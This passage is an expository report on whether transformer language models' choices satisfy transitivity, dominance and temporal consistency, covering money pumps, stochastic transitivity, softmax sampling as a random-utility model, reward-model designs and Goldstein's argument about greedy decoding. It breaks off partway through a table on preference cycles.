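# Transitivity, dominance and temporal consistency in transformer language models

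## What do the three requirements say, and how does a language model choose?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among options, especially when the results are uncertain. It mostly leaves open what the agent should want and requires only that its choices be consistent with each other. Transitivity rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Dominance rules out choosing an option that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. Temporal consistency requires the agent to carry out its plans unless it learns something relevant in the meantime.

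A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Today's models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017, and their developers first train them to predict the next piece of text. People now also use them to help make decisions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists criminal justice, hiring, law, medicine and national security among the fields that do this. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) adds negotiation, lending and advice on household savings. Does anything in the design of transformers make their choices meet the three requirements, or is any coherence they show a statistical product of training?

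The answer matters financially to anyone who delegates choices to a model. A principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts, cannot specify in advance what she would want in every case, so the model's own tendencies decide the rest. Buchanan and Foster argue that a model can reason well and still choose in ways that reveal no stable preference. When two goals conflict, such as a higher return and a lower risk, no choice is correct in the way that a sum is correct. If the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, a counterparty who notices can drain the principal's account through repeated trades.

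### Preferences and transitivity

A preference relation records, for any two options, whether an agent prefers one, prefers the other or is indifferent. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) use "prefers" to mean that a language model behaves as if an ordering of the options produced its choices, without claiming anything about its internal mechanism. The rest of this report needs no stronger definition.

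Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. People often don't meet this requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The book *Money-Pump Arguments* shows how easily someone with a decent reason for each preference can violate it. An academic in 1955 compares three contracts: A is a full professorship at 5,000 dollars, B an associate professorship at 5,500 and C an assistant professorship at 6,000. When two salaries are close, he goes by prestige, so he prefers A to B and B to C. The pay gap between A and C is large enough to outweigh the prestige,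 so he prefers C to A, which completes a cycle.

If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, each option can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher number. This is impossible if the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because A's number would have to be higher than itself. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality always requires transitivity. For example, a drinker may be indifferent between any two cups of coffee that differ by one grain of sugar, yet prefer the unsweetened cup to one with 999 grains. But this example challenges only the transitivity of indifference, not the case against cycles of strict preference.

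The usual argument against strict cycles is the money pump. In this argument, an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a fee of 1 for any swap to something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and the agent accepts each swap and pays 1 each time. It now holds A again but is 3 poorer, and the trader can begin another round. The agent found each trade acceptable on its own, but it could have kept A without paying anything.

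According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument assumes that the agent can weigh money together with the options, and that every preferred swap remains worth some fee to it, however much it has already paid. One objection is that an agent that knows all three offers in advance can reason backwards. It would accept the last trade, so accepting the second means ending up with A minus the fees, which it likes less than C. It therefore takes the first trade, refuses the second and keeps C.

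*Money-Pump Arguments* answers with a different sequence, in which the trader asks for payment upfront. The agent holds A and can pay a small fee at once to keep it and end the game. If it declines, the trader offers B for A, and if it declines that too, C for A. The agent would accept the last offer. Looking ahead to this, it would accept B at the previous offer, since it prefers B to C. Its choice at the start is therefore between A minus the fee and B, and it pays the fee despite its foresight. A language model that meets each offer in a fresh conversation cannot look ahead unless someone includes the other offers in its text, so the simple pump is more relevant for many deployments.

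The counterpart for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone who assigns a probability of 0.51 to both a statement and its negation will pay 1.02 for a pair of bets that returns exactly 1.

### Dominance

An option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. For gambles, the respects are usually the possible states of the world. Suppose gambles X and Y depend on the same fair coin toss. X pays 10 on heads and 5 on tails, and Y pays 8 on heads and 5 on tails. X pays more on heads and the same on tails, so it dominates Y statewise. Almost no one thinks it is rational for an agent who wants money to pick Y.

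First-order stochastic dominance can rank two gambles even when each does better in a different state. Suppose a fair coin is flipped, and V pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails, while W pays nothing on heads and 8 on tails. V does not dominate W statewise, because W does better on tails. But for any amount, V gives at least as good a chance as W of winning that much or more, and it gives a better chance for amounts between 8 and 10. An agent that cares only about the amount and its probability should therefore prefer V.

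Some experiments use "dominance" in a looser sense. Buchanan and Foster count an asset as dominant if it has a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation (a measure of how widely the return varies). They acknowledge that rationality alone does not require anyone to respect this mean-risk dominance. For example, a sure payment of 5 mean-risk dominates an even chance of 0 or 8, which has an expected value of 4. But only the gamble can pay 8, and an agent whose utility is the square of the payout prefers the gamble, whose expected utility is 32, to the sure payment, whose utility is 25. This agent is risk-seeking but breaks no axiom of expected utility theory. A model that passes a test of mean-risk dominance has shown ordinary caution as well as a grasp of what is better.

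### Temporal consistency

Suppose a model manages a yearly budget. In January it plans to keep a fifth of the money for repairs in December. In November it spends that money on furniture, though it has learned nothing new about repairs or prices. This is a failure of temporal consistency because the later choice departs from the earlier plan and no new information explains the change.

Researchers easily mix this up with two other properties. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates all three with formal definitions, in terms of payments at different dates:

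- Time consistency: the ranking of two dated payments stays the same as the date of evaluation moves forward. An agent who today prefers 105 dollars in five weeks to 100 dollars in four still prefers the 105 when the fourth week arrives.
- Stationarity: at any one moment, the ranking depends only on the amounts and the gap between the dates. An agent who prefers 100 dollars today to 105 next week also prefers 100 in four weeks to 105 in five. This is discounting without preference reversals.
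- Time invariance: the calendar date makes no difference. Asked in March or in April to choose between money now and more money in a week, the agent answers alike.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third, but none implies another on its own. Someone may prefer 100 today to 105 next week, prefer 105 in five weeks to 100 in four, and then, four weeks later, still choose to wait for the 105. Her preferences are neither stationary nor time invariant, but they are time consistent, because she follows her plan. Halevy found people like this in a classroom experiment. Students chose between earlier and later payments, then faced the later pair again some weeks afterwards. More than half were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. Among the students who departed from their earlier choices, about half had stationary preferences.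 Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that the well-known claim that group decisions are bound to be time inconsistent rests on conflating these properties.

Time invariance, stationarity and temporal consistency require different tests on language models. Sending a model the same question on Monday and on Friday checks time invariance at most. Asking it in one session about payments at various delays checks stationarity. To check temporal consistency, an experimenter has to get a plan from the model, let the situation develop, and then see whether the model follows the plan.

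### From text to a choice

A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Its input is the context: all the text it has been given, including whatever it has itself written so far. Chat models are typically "decoder-only" transformers, which means that the computation at each position in the text can draw on earlier positions and never on later ones. One pass of the context through the network yields a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

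$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number that whoever runs the model can set. If the token "A" has a logit of 2, the token "B" has a logit of 1, and we ignore all other tokens, then "A" gets a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. Lowering the temperature toward zero moves all the probability to the top token, while raising it without limit makes every token in the vocabulary equally likely, so the output becomes gibberish.

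The program then picks a token, either by drawing one at random according to the probabilities or by always taking the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. The draw is the only random step. The program appends the token to the context and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is finished.

Experimenters usually force the model to choose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two states of the world, labelled them A and B, and asked the model which it would prefer, telling it to respond with only the letter. They asked repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and counted the answers. Wasson and colleagues labelled their options 1 and 2, stopped the process just before the draw, and read the probabilities of the two labels instead of counting answers. On average, the two labels together had between 98.4% and 99.99% of the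 probability, depending on the model, so rescaling their probabilities to sum to one discarded very little of the total. With human subjects, researchers can only estimate such probabilities from many repeated trials.

The shortcut measures the model's choice before it has done any reasoning. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning becomes part of the context for the final choice. The probability of choosing A is then an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, weighted by how likely each version is, and it can't be read from a single pass. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off in all five of their models for this reason, and Buchanan and Foster also tested only models that answer at once. People who delegate real decisions to models may well leave reasoning on, so results of this kind apply to them only with some caution.

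### Transitivity when choices are random

If a model picks A over B in 70% of draws, a single choice of B is very weak evidence about whether its preferences are transitive. Choice theorists therefore define transitivity in terms of choice probabilities.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that, in the same situation, A beats C at a rate at least as high as the larger of the other two. If A beats B in 70% of draws and B beats C in 80%, the weak condition requires A to beat C in at least 50% of draws, and the strong condition requires at least 80%.

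These conditions rest on two different accounts of why choices vary. In a single-score model, each option has one fixed score, and independent noise affects each comparison. In the Bradley–Terry model, the best-known example, the log-odds that one option beats another equal the difference between their scores. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, A beats B in 73% of draws, B beats C in 73%, and A beats C in 88%. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains why strong stochastic transitivity follows. If only the options' positions on a line matter, the distance from A to C is at least as large as the distance from A to B and the distance from B to C.

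However, the noise has to be the same size for every option. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstone model, which uses bell-curve noise, and let each option have its own variance. If A, B and C have average scores of 1, 0 and −1 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5, A beats B in 84% of draws, B beats C in 60%, and A beats C in only 69%. These probabilities meet the weak condition but not the strong one, so a good fit to this version of the model is weaker evidence of order than it might seem.

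*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that Bradley–Terry, a single-score model, underlies both Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard built from human votes between pairs of chatbots, and most of the reward models that developers use to train chatbots on human feedback. It also reports that voters favor one near-copy of a chatbot over another more decisively than the scores imply, a pattern that no assignment of one score per chatbot can reproduce.

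The rival account is a mixture of orderings, in which the agent draws a complete ranking at random for each choice and follows it. Each ranking is transitive, but the resulting choice probabilities need not be. Suppose an agent uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability two-thirds, which violates even weak stochastic transitivity. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with one agent's rankings in place of voters. Chawla and colleagues suggest that language models may work somewhat like this, because they learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values.

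Mixtures have a limit of their own. For any three options, the rate of A over B plus the rate of B over C, minus the rate of A over C, can never exceed 1. Wasson and colleagues use this inequality to show that weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model are independent of each other, with two sets of rates that appear in the third and fourth rows here:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong | Mixture of orderings |
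|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | holds | holds | possible |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | holds | fails | possible |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | holds | fails | impossible |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | fails | fails | possible |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | fails | fails | impossible |

Papers in this literature use "random utility model" in two ways. Chawla and colleagues use it for a fixed score plus noise, and Buchanan and Foster use it for logits plus the noise that temperature adds. Wasson and colleagues use "general random utility model" for a mixture of orderings, which *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) calls the mixture model of transitive preference. The mixture model is broader, because adding a draw of noise to fixed scores always puts the options in some order. Evidence against every mixture of orderings is therefore also evidence against fixed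 scores plus noise, but the reverse doesn't hold. Readers need to check which model a paper means when it says it "rejected random utility".

### Structural and emergent properties

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts. A property is structural if the way the model is built guarantees it for every possible setting of the weights. It is emergent if it holds, fully or partly, only because of the weights that training produced.

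Softmax probabilities sum to one as a structural property, since the formula guarantees it for any logits. Risk aversion is emergent, since further training can change it while the architecture stays the same. Buchanan and Foster found that every model they tested was risk-averse. They then trained one open model further on targets they chose, which gave it the degree of risk aversion they had specified.

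A property is not structural if even one setting of the weights breaks it, so no number of trained models that respect it can show that it is structural. A perfect score on a transitivity benchmark, for example, does not show that transitivity is structural. A structural property survives further training and unfamiliar prompts, whereas an emergent one may hold only in conditions close to those in which it was measured. Buchanan and Foster describe their axioms, transitivity and dominance among them, as "not mechanical consequences of the architecture". They allow one exception, for the options within a single prompt, because the logits there are plain numbers, which cannot form a cycle.

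## What does the architecture guarantee whatever the weights?

Within a single context, a transformer's ranking of tokens is complete and transitive, as decision theory requires of rational preferences. Every token has exactly one logit, so any two tokens can be compared, though they may tie. If "A" has a higher logit than "B", and "B" a higher one than "C", then "A" has a higher one than "C". The softmax preserves this order at every positive temperature, because a higher logit always means a higher probability. None of this depends on training, so a network with random weights ranks its tokens as consistently as a trained one.

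The odds of two tokens are just as orderly. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the sum over the vocabulary:

$$\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$$

The odds between two tokens depend only on the gap between their logits and the temperature. If the logit of "A" leads that of "B" by 1 at a temperature of 1, the odds are 2.72 to 1 in favor of "A", whatever the logits of the other tokens. This is Luce's choice rule, which the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 as a law of human choice. The lead of "A" over "C" is also always its lead over "B" plus the lead of "B" over "C".

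Two practical details weaken these properties. First, a vocabulary often contains several versions of a letter, for example with and without a leading space, and Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of all versions of a label. The ranking of labels can then change with the temperature. Suppose "A" has one version with a logit of 2, and "B" has two versions with logits of 1.5 each. At a temperature of 1, "B" gets 55% of their joint probability, but at 0.5, "A" gets 58%. Second, many programs truncate the distribution by discarding the least probable tokens before the draw. A discarded token has zero probability, however close its logit was to those of the remaining tokens. Luce's rule then fails, so Buchanan and Foster kept the whole vocabulary in their experiments.

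### Sampling as utility plus noise

Buchanan and Foster prove that drawing a token from the softmax is equivalent to a standard economic model of human choice. In that model, each option has a fixed utility, random noise shifts it, and the option with the highest total wins. For tokens, the total is

$$U_i = z_i + T\varepsilon_i$$

where the logit zᵢ acts as the utility and the temperature T sets the size of the noise. The noise terms εᵢ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve on which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ).

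Token i wins if, for every other token j, εⱼ is less than εᵢ + (zᵢ − zⱼ)/T. Suppose εᵢ has the value x. Since the draws are independent, the probability that all the other tokens fall short is a product:

$$\prod_{j \neq i} \exp\left(-e^{-x}\, e^{(z_j - z_i)/T}\right)$$

To average over all values of x, we multiply this by the Gumbel density, e⁻ˣ exp(−e⁻ˣ), and integrate. The factor exp(−e⁻ˣ) is exactly the term that the product leaves out, the one for j = i, because the gap between a token and itself is zero. Putting it back turns the exponents into a sum over the whole vocabulary, which we can call K:

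$$K = \sum_j e^{(z_j - z_i)/T}$$

The integrand is now e⁻ˣ exp(−K e⁻ˣ). Substituting t = e⁻ˣ gives

$$P(i) = \int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt = \frac{1}{K} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

which is the softmax formula. The program that runs the model does not have to add any Gumbel noise. The two procedures pick each token with the same probability, so nobody could tell them apart from the choices.

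Economists call this model the conditional logit and associate it with Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s.

The equivalence holds for every possible list of logits, so it is structural, but it concerns only one list at a time. To connect different prompts, Buchanan and Foster write the logit of option i in context x as κVᵢ(x) + ζ(x), where V is the utility, κ is a scale that they assume is the same in all prompts, and ζ is a shift that affects all tokens equally. If V can vary with the context, this formula fits any logits. It becomes a claim about preferences only if an option keeps its utility from one prompt to the next. They therefore treat the axioms as restrictions to test.

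### Three prompts, three rankings

To test transitivity with pairwise questions, an experimenter asks "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?". These are three contexts, and the network computes a separate list of logits for each. Suppose the lists are as follows, at a temperature of 1:

| Context | Logit of "A" | Logit of "B" | Logit of "C" | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A or B?" | 1 | 0 | −9 | A, 73% |
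| "B or C?" | −9 | 1 | 0 | B, 73% |
| "C or A?" | 0 | −9 | 1 | C, 73% |

Each row ranks the three tokens without a cycle. But the model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each in 73% of draws, which violates weak stochastic transitivity.

The rows contain the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the same three that produce Condorcet's voting paradox. In a mixture of orderings, the agent draws its ranking without regard to the question, so it cannot follow all three preferences in such a cycle more than two-thirds of the time each. Here the question determines the ranking, so this limit does not apply. The rate of choosing A over B plus the rate of B over C, minus the rate of A over C, is 0.73 + 0.73 − 0.27 = 1.19, and no mixture of orderings can exceed 1. A model can therefore fit the economists' utility-plus-noise account perfectly in every prompt and still violate even the broadest version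 of that account across three prompts.

Changing the temperature does not remove the cycle. At a temperature of 2, the probability of each choice falls to 62%. A mixture of orderings could produce these probabilities, but the more likely choices still form a cycle. Greedy decoding makes the cycle certain. The chain rule of probability, which multiplies token probabilities to give the probability of a whole text, also holds for any weights, but it relates a context only to its own continuations.

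The architecture guarantees independence of irrelevant alternatives among the tokens in one context, but not across prompts that offer different options. Within one context, changing the logit of "C" doesn't affect the odds of "A" against "B". Adding option C to the prompt creates a new context in which the network computes all the logits afresh, so those odds can change.

### Can a transformer have such weights?

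The table proves something about transformers only if some setting of the weights produces it. The same weights process all three prompts, so the logits for one prompt might conceivably limit what the logits for the others can be.

One way this could happen is if the network ended up in the same internal state after different prompts. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, with probability one, any two different prompts lead to different final states in a decoder-only transformer that starts from random weights and goes through any finite number of ordinary training steps. The final state is the list of numbers from which the network computes its logits. Billions of comparisons between prompts on six existing models found no two that led to the same final state. Someone could still build an exception by hand. For example, if the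 tokens "B" and "C" enter the network as exactly the same numbers, "A or B?" and "A or C?" produce identical logits.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend this result from internal states to next-token probabilities, under the same assumptions. If the extension is right, even "A or B?" and "B or A?" almost surely yield different probabilities. But the differences may be tiny or affect only tokens that nobody would give as an answer. The fact that prompts lead to different outputs also doesn't show that the outputs can form a cycle.

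*Next-token prediction capacity* (Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis, 2024) proves a stronger result. For any number of different contexts, and any nonzero next-token probabilities for each, a one-layer decoder-only transformer with enough parameters can match all the probabilities exactly. The number of parameters required is the number of contexts times the vocabulary size, up to a constant factor. For three prompts and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this is on the order of 300,000 parameters, while large models have billions.

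Their proof also shows why shared weights are no obstacle. The attention part of the network, which combines information from different positions, can turn each context into a different number. If the next part has at least as many neurons as there are contexts, it can turn these numbers into linearly independent lists, meaning that no list is a weighted sum of the others. Output weights that give the desired logits can then be found by solving linear equations, which have a solution for any target.

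The better-known theorem on what transformers can represent is less suited to this purpose. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) showed in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* that transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain. Their proof uses a similar idea. Attention can give the word "I" one value in "I am happy" and another in "I am Bob", and later layers can map each value to any output. But their networks leave out layer normalization, a standard component that rescales the internal numbers, and let each position draw on later positions. The approximation is also close only on average over the domain, so it could be poor at three particular prompts.

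Proofs of this kind often assume that a computer can store numbers with unlimited precision. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, argue that such assumptions overstate what real transformers can do. They worked out exactly which rules a transformer can follow with fixed precision. It can check which symbols have occurred earlier and combine such checks, but it cannot, for example, reliably recognize properly nested brackets, even when the depth of nesting is limited. A model can produce the cycle with these checks alone, by favoring A if no C has occurred, B if no A has occurred, and C if no B has occurred. It doesn't need high precision either, since any three positive gaps form a cycle, however small they are.

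So the architecture does not guarantee transitivity across prompts. A single-score model such as Bradley–Terry has a stricter property than transitivity. Its gaps must add up across prompts, so A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, minus A's lead over C, must be exactly zero. In the table, this quantity is 1 + 1 − (−1) = 3. The result of Nikolaou and colleagues relies on the fact that a sufficiently smooth function of the weights is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The sum of gaps is such a function, and the counterexample shows that it is not zero everywhere. Under their assumptions, a trained transformer therefore has essentially no chance of following one fixed set of scores exactly.

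Transitivity is a weaker requirement because it depends only on which option the model prefers in each pair. If every preference is clear, small changes in the weights do not reverse any of them. Transitive settings can therefore occupy a substantial part of the space of possible weights, so training can find them. Buchanan and Foster encouraged transitivity when they fine-tuned a model toward a chosen attitude to risk. They added a penalty that grows as the sum of gaps moves away from zero, which would have been unnecessary if the architecture already kept the sum at zero.

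### Why dominance is different

The architecture guarantees transitivity within one context, but it doesn't guarantee dominance even there. Logits rank tokens, and in a forced choice the tokens are only labels for the options. Take the earlier gambles X and Y, which pay the same on tails, while on heads X pays 10 and Y pays 8. Dominance requires the label for X to have the higher logit, whether that label is "A" or "B". The softmax can't enforce this, because its input is only the logits, not the payoffs. If a model's weights give "A" a logit lead of 1 over "B" in every prompt, its ranking of the tokens is transitive, but it chooses Y in 73% of draws whenever Y is listed as option A.

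The rest of the network receives the payoffs, but as text. "10" and "8" are entries in its vocabulary (or sequences of entries), and only training makes the weights reflect that 10 is more than 8. A designer could build dominance into a conventional program by having it take the payoffs as numbers, score each option with a formula that rises with every payoff, and always pick the option with the highest score.

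Random sampling can also make a model pick the worse option, even if it always gives the better one the higher logit. The exponential function never reaches zero, so at any positive temperature, the softmax gives every token some probability as long as the logits are finite. If the better option's logit is higher by 5 and the temperature is 1, the model picks the worse option in 0.67% of draws. Greedy decoding would prevent these errors. Buchanan and Foster count a model as respecting dominance if the better option is more probable than the worse one, so a model with a perfect score on their measure can still occasionally choose a dominated option.

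For the same reason, a model always has some chance of giving an answer that is not on the menu. The program that runs the model can prevent this by blocking all tokens except the permitted labels. But this doesn't prevent the model from choosing a dominated option, because that option is one of the permitted answers.

### A design that rules out cycles

Developers already use transformers in a way that guarantees transitivity. During post-training, they often use a reward model, a network that scores a chatbot's answers. It reads the user's request and one answer, y, and returns a single number, r(y). The Bradley–Terry formula, applied outside the network, then turns the difference between two answers' scores into the odds that one beats the other. Because the rival answer is never in the network's context, r(y) is the same in every comparison. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in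 *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that such scores strictly enforce transitivity. The transformer inside can be of the same type as one that produces the three-prompt cycle, because the guarantee comes from putting one option in each context and leaving the comparison to a formula.

A user could try the same with a chatbot, by asking it to rate each option in a separate conversation and choosing the one with the higher rating. This rules out cycles only if each option's rating is fixed. Suppose instead that the chatbot samples its ratings, with equal probability, from 2, 4 and 9 for A, 1, 6 and 8 for B, and 3, 5 and 7 for C. A then outscores B in five of the nine possible pairs of ratings, B outscores C in five of nine, and C outscores A in five of nine. Greedy decoding avoids this cycle, as does comparing the options' average ratings, which are all 5.

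Separate scoring has other advantages over pair models, which read two answers in one context and predict which is better (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*). Comparing 100 answers with each other takes 100 passes through the network with separate scoring, but 4,950 with a pair model, even if it reads each pair in only one order. A pair model's prediction also depends on which answer comes first, because attention runs only backward and the network encodes positions. Developers shuffle the order during training to reduce this effect, but the paper reports that the predictions remain highly asymmetric.

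A network that scores each option separately can no longer judge an option in relation to its rival. It cannot follow the rule of the academic who goes by prestige when two salaries are close and by pay when they are far apart, because whether two salaries are close depends on both of them. In his case this may be an advantage, as his rule leads to a cycle. But a developer may want a model of human preferences to represent cycles where they exist. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a group's pooled preferences may not be transitive even if every individual's are. When the data contain A over B, B over C, and C over A equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, so the model gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. In experiments on cyclic preferences by Zhang and colleagues, Bradley–Terry reward models likewise did no better than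 guessing.

Huang and colleagues use a theorem from game theory to show that a single score per option leaves out cyclic preferences. If swapping two options only flips the sign of the gap between them, any set of gaps splits in exactly one way into a transitive part, made up of differences between scores, and a cyclic part, which averages to zero for each option. Each option's score is its average lead over all the options, including a lead of zero over itself.

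Suppose A leads B by 3, B leads C by 1, and C leads A by 1. The scores are 2/3 for A, 0 for C and −2/3 for B. Subtracting the score differences from the leads leaves a pure cycle, in which A leads B, B leads C, and C leads A by 5/3 each. The scores put C above B, although B wins their direct comparison. If all three leads are 1, as in the three-prompt example, the scores are all zero and the preferences are purely cyclic.

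Zhang and colleagues designed a model that keeps the cyclic part without reading two answers at once. It reads one answer at a time but returns a list of numbers, a vector, instead of a single score. A fixed formula combines two vectors in such a way that swapping them exactly reverses the result. If three answers have vectors of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart, each beats the next in 70% of comparisons, all the way around. The three designs therefore have different structural properties:

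| Design | Options in each context | Can choices form a cycle? | Can listing order matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair model, or a chatbot asked "A or B?" | Two | Yes | Yes |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | One | No | No |
| Vector model of Zhang and colleagues | One | Yes | No |

Training a chatbot with a Bradley–Terry reward model does not guarantee that its choices will be transitive. Training may make cycles rarer, but the chatbot still processes both options in one context when a user asks it to choose between them, and some weights still produce a cycle.

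## Does next-token prediction make incoherent choices unavoidable?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that large language models will always have intransitive preferences, however large they become. His argument relies only on the facts that a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and that a program picks the output from those probabilities, by greedy decoding or sampling, so it does not depend on the transformer design. He argues that a language model's choices are exploitable because it picks the most likely description of an action rather than the action with the highest expected value.

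The theorem of Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis rules out a guarantee that a model will make incoherent choices whatever its weights, because for any finite list of prompts, some weights produce almost certain answers that are all consistent with one another. The argument that incoherence is unavoidable therefore needs an assumption about which probabilities a model has, and Goldstein assumes semantic coherence.

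### Semantic coherence

A model is semantically coherent if its token probabilities match a single probability distribution over the propositions that the strings express. A coherent model that assigns "yes" a probability of 70% after "Is A true?" must assign "no" 70% after "Is A not true?". It also cannot assign "yes" 80% for A, 80% for B and 100% for "A and B", because a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. Real models assign some probability to replies that are neither yes nor no, such as a complaint about the question, so the condition applies only to the share of "yes" among yes-or-no answers.

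Goldstein gives two reasons why an ideally rational model would meet this condition. The first, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is that reasoning by manipulating sentences preserves truth only if it respects what the sentences mean. The second is the "reversal curse", in which some models that had learned from the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" could not say who the first woman in space was. This looks like a failure of rationality, and semantic coherence explains why. GPT-4 had the problem much less than GPT-3, which suggests that models come closer to the ideal as they grow.

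Real models are unlikely to meet the condition exactly, since it requires exact equalities between probabilities in different contexts. Ordinary training has essentially no chance of producing these equalities, for the same reason that it has essentially no chance of producing one fixed set of Bradley–Terry scores. Goldstein treats semantic coherence as an ideal and accepts that, for readers who reject it, his result shows only that if a model's token probabilities are semantically coherent, its outputs are not coherent.

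### From yes-or-no answers to a Dutch book

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether horse A will win a race, and the same when asked about horse B in that race. Only one horse can win, so a semantically coherent model must give "yes" a probability of 0.8 when asked whether A or B will win. With greedy decoding, it gives three answers that can't all be true: A won't win, B won't win, and one of them will.

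Philosophers disagree about whether this is irrational. Timothy Williamson holds that people should assert only what they know, and nobody can know three statements that contradict each other. Others think it is fine to assert one's best guess. In the race, the contradictory answers are the best available for someone who earns a point for each correct answer, because exactly two of them are right whichever horse wins. The consistent answers "yes, no, yes" get 1.8 right on average, and "no, no, no" gets 1.4.

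Goldstein expects some readers to accept this, so he turns to bets, where incoherence costs money. A user now asks the model how likely each statement is, on a scale from 0% to 100%. The model's token probabilities reflect three hypotheses about the true chances:

| | Weight | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
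| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Greedy answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each hypothesis is coherent on its own. The greedy answers for A and B come from hypothesis 1, which has the largest weight, 0.4, and gives a 70% chance of A or B. But hypotheses 2 and 3 both give a 30% chance of A or B, and their combined weight is 0.6, so the greedy answer for A or B is 30%. The greedy answers for A and B therefore don't sum to the greedy answer for A or B.

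To turn them into a Dutch book, Goldstein asks the model at what price it would be indifferent between buying and selling a bet that pays 100 dollars if a given statement is true. The model's prices are 30 dollars for A, 40 for B, and 30 for "A or B". A bookmaker can then sell the model the bets on A and B for a total of 70 dollars and buy the bet on "A or B" from it for 30, which leaves the model down 40 dollars. It cannot recover this loss, because if either horse wins, it collects 100 dollars on one bet and pays out 100 on another, and if neither wins, no more money changes hands.

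A person who is unsure about the chances can avoid this by averaging them. Her probability for A is then 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%, and the same calculation gives 25% for B and 46% for A or B. The first two add up to the third because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages. The most probable value of a sum, however, can differ from the sum of the most probable values of its parts.

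Anyone who runs a language model can also apply this remedy with a program that reads the probability of each possible answer, or samples many answers, and reports the average. In this example, the predictions contain enough information for coherent prices, and the incoherence comes from the rule that picks one answer.

The example also depends on its numbers. If one hypothesis has more than half of the weight, it determines every greedy answer, so the answers are coherent. In a footnote, Goldstein therefore requires that the most likely hypothesis has a weight below 0.5, and that the other hypotheses disagree about A and about B but agree about "A or B". If hypothesis 3 gave B a chance of 15% instead of 10%, it would give "A or B" a chance of 35%. The other hypotheses would then no longer agree on 30%, and the greedy answers for A, B and "A or B" would be 30%, 40% and 70%, which add up.

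He also asks such a model whether the chance of A or B is either 30% or 35%. Those two values have a combined weight of 0.6, so the model answers yes, which contradicts its other answers. But this contradiction resembles the one about the race. The model's prices still add up, so a bookmaker can't use them for a Dutch book.

### The preference cycle

The argument about preferences has the same form, with orderings in place of hypotheses about chances. A user asks the model to choose between two of three actions at a time, in separate conversations. The model's token probabilities reflect four possible orderings:

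| Ordering | Probability | Prefers A to B | Prefers B to C | Prefers C to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | yes | yes | no |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | no | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | yes | no | yes |
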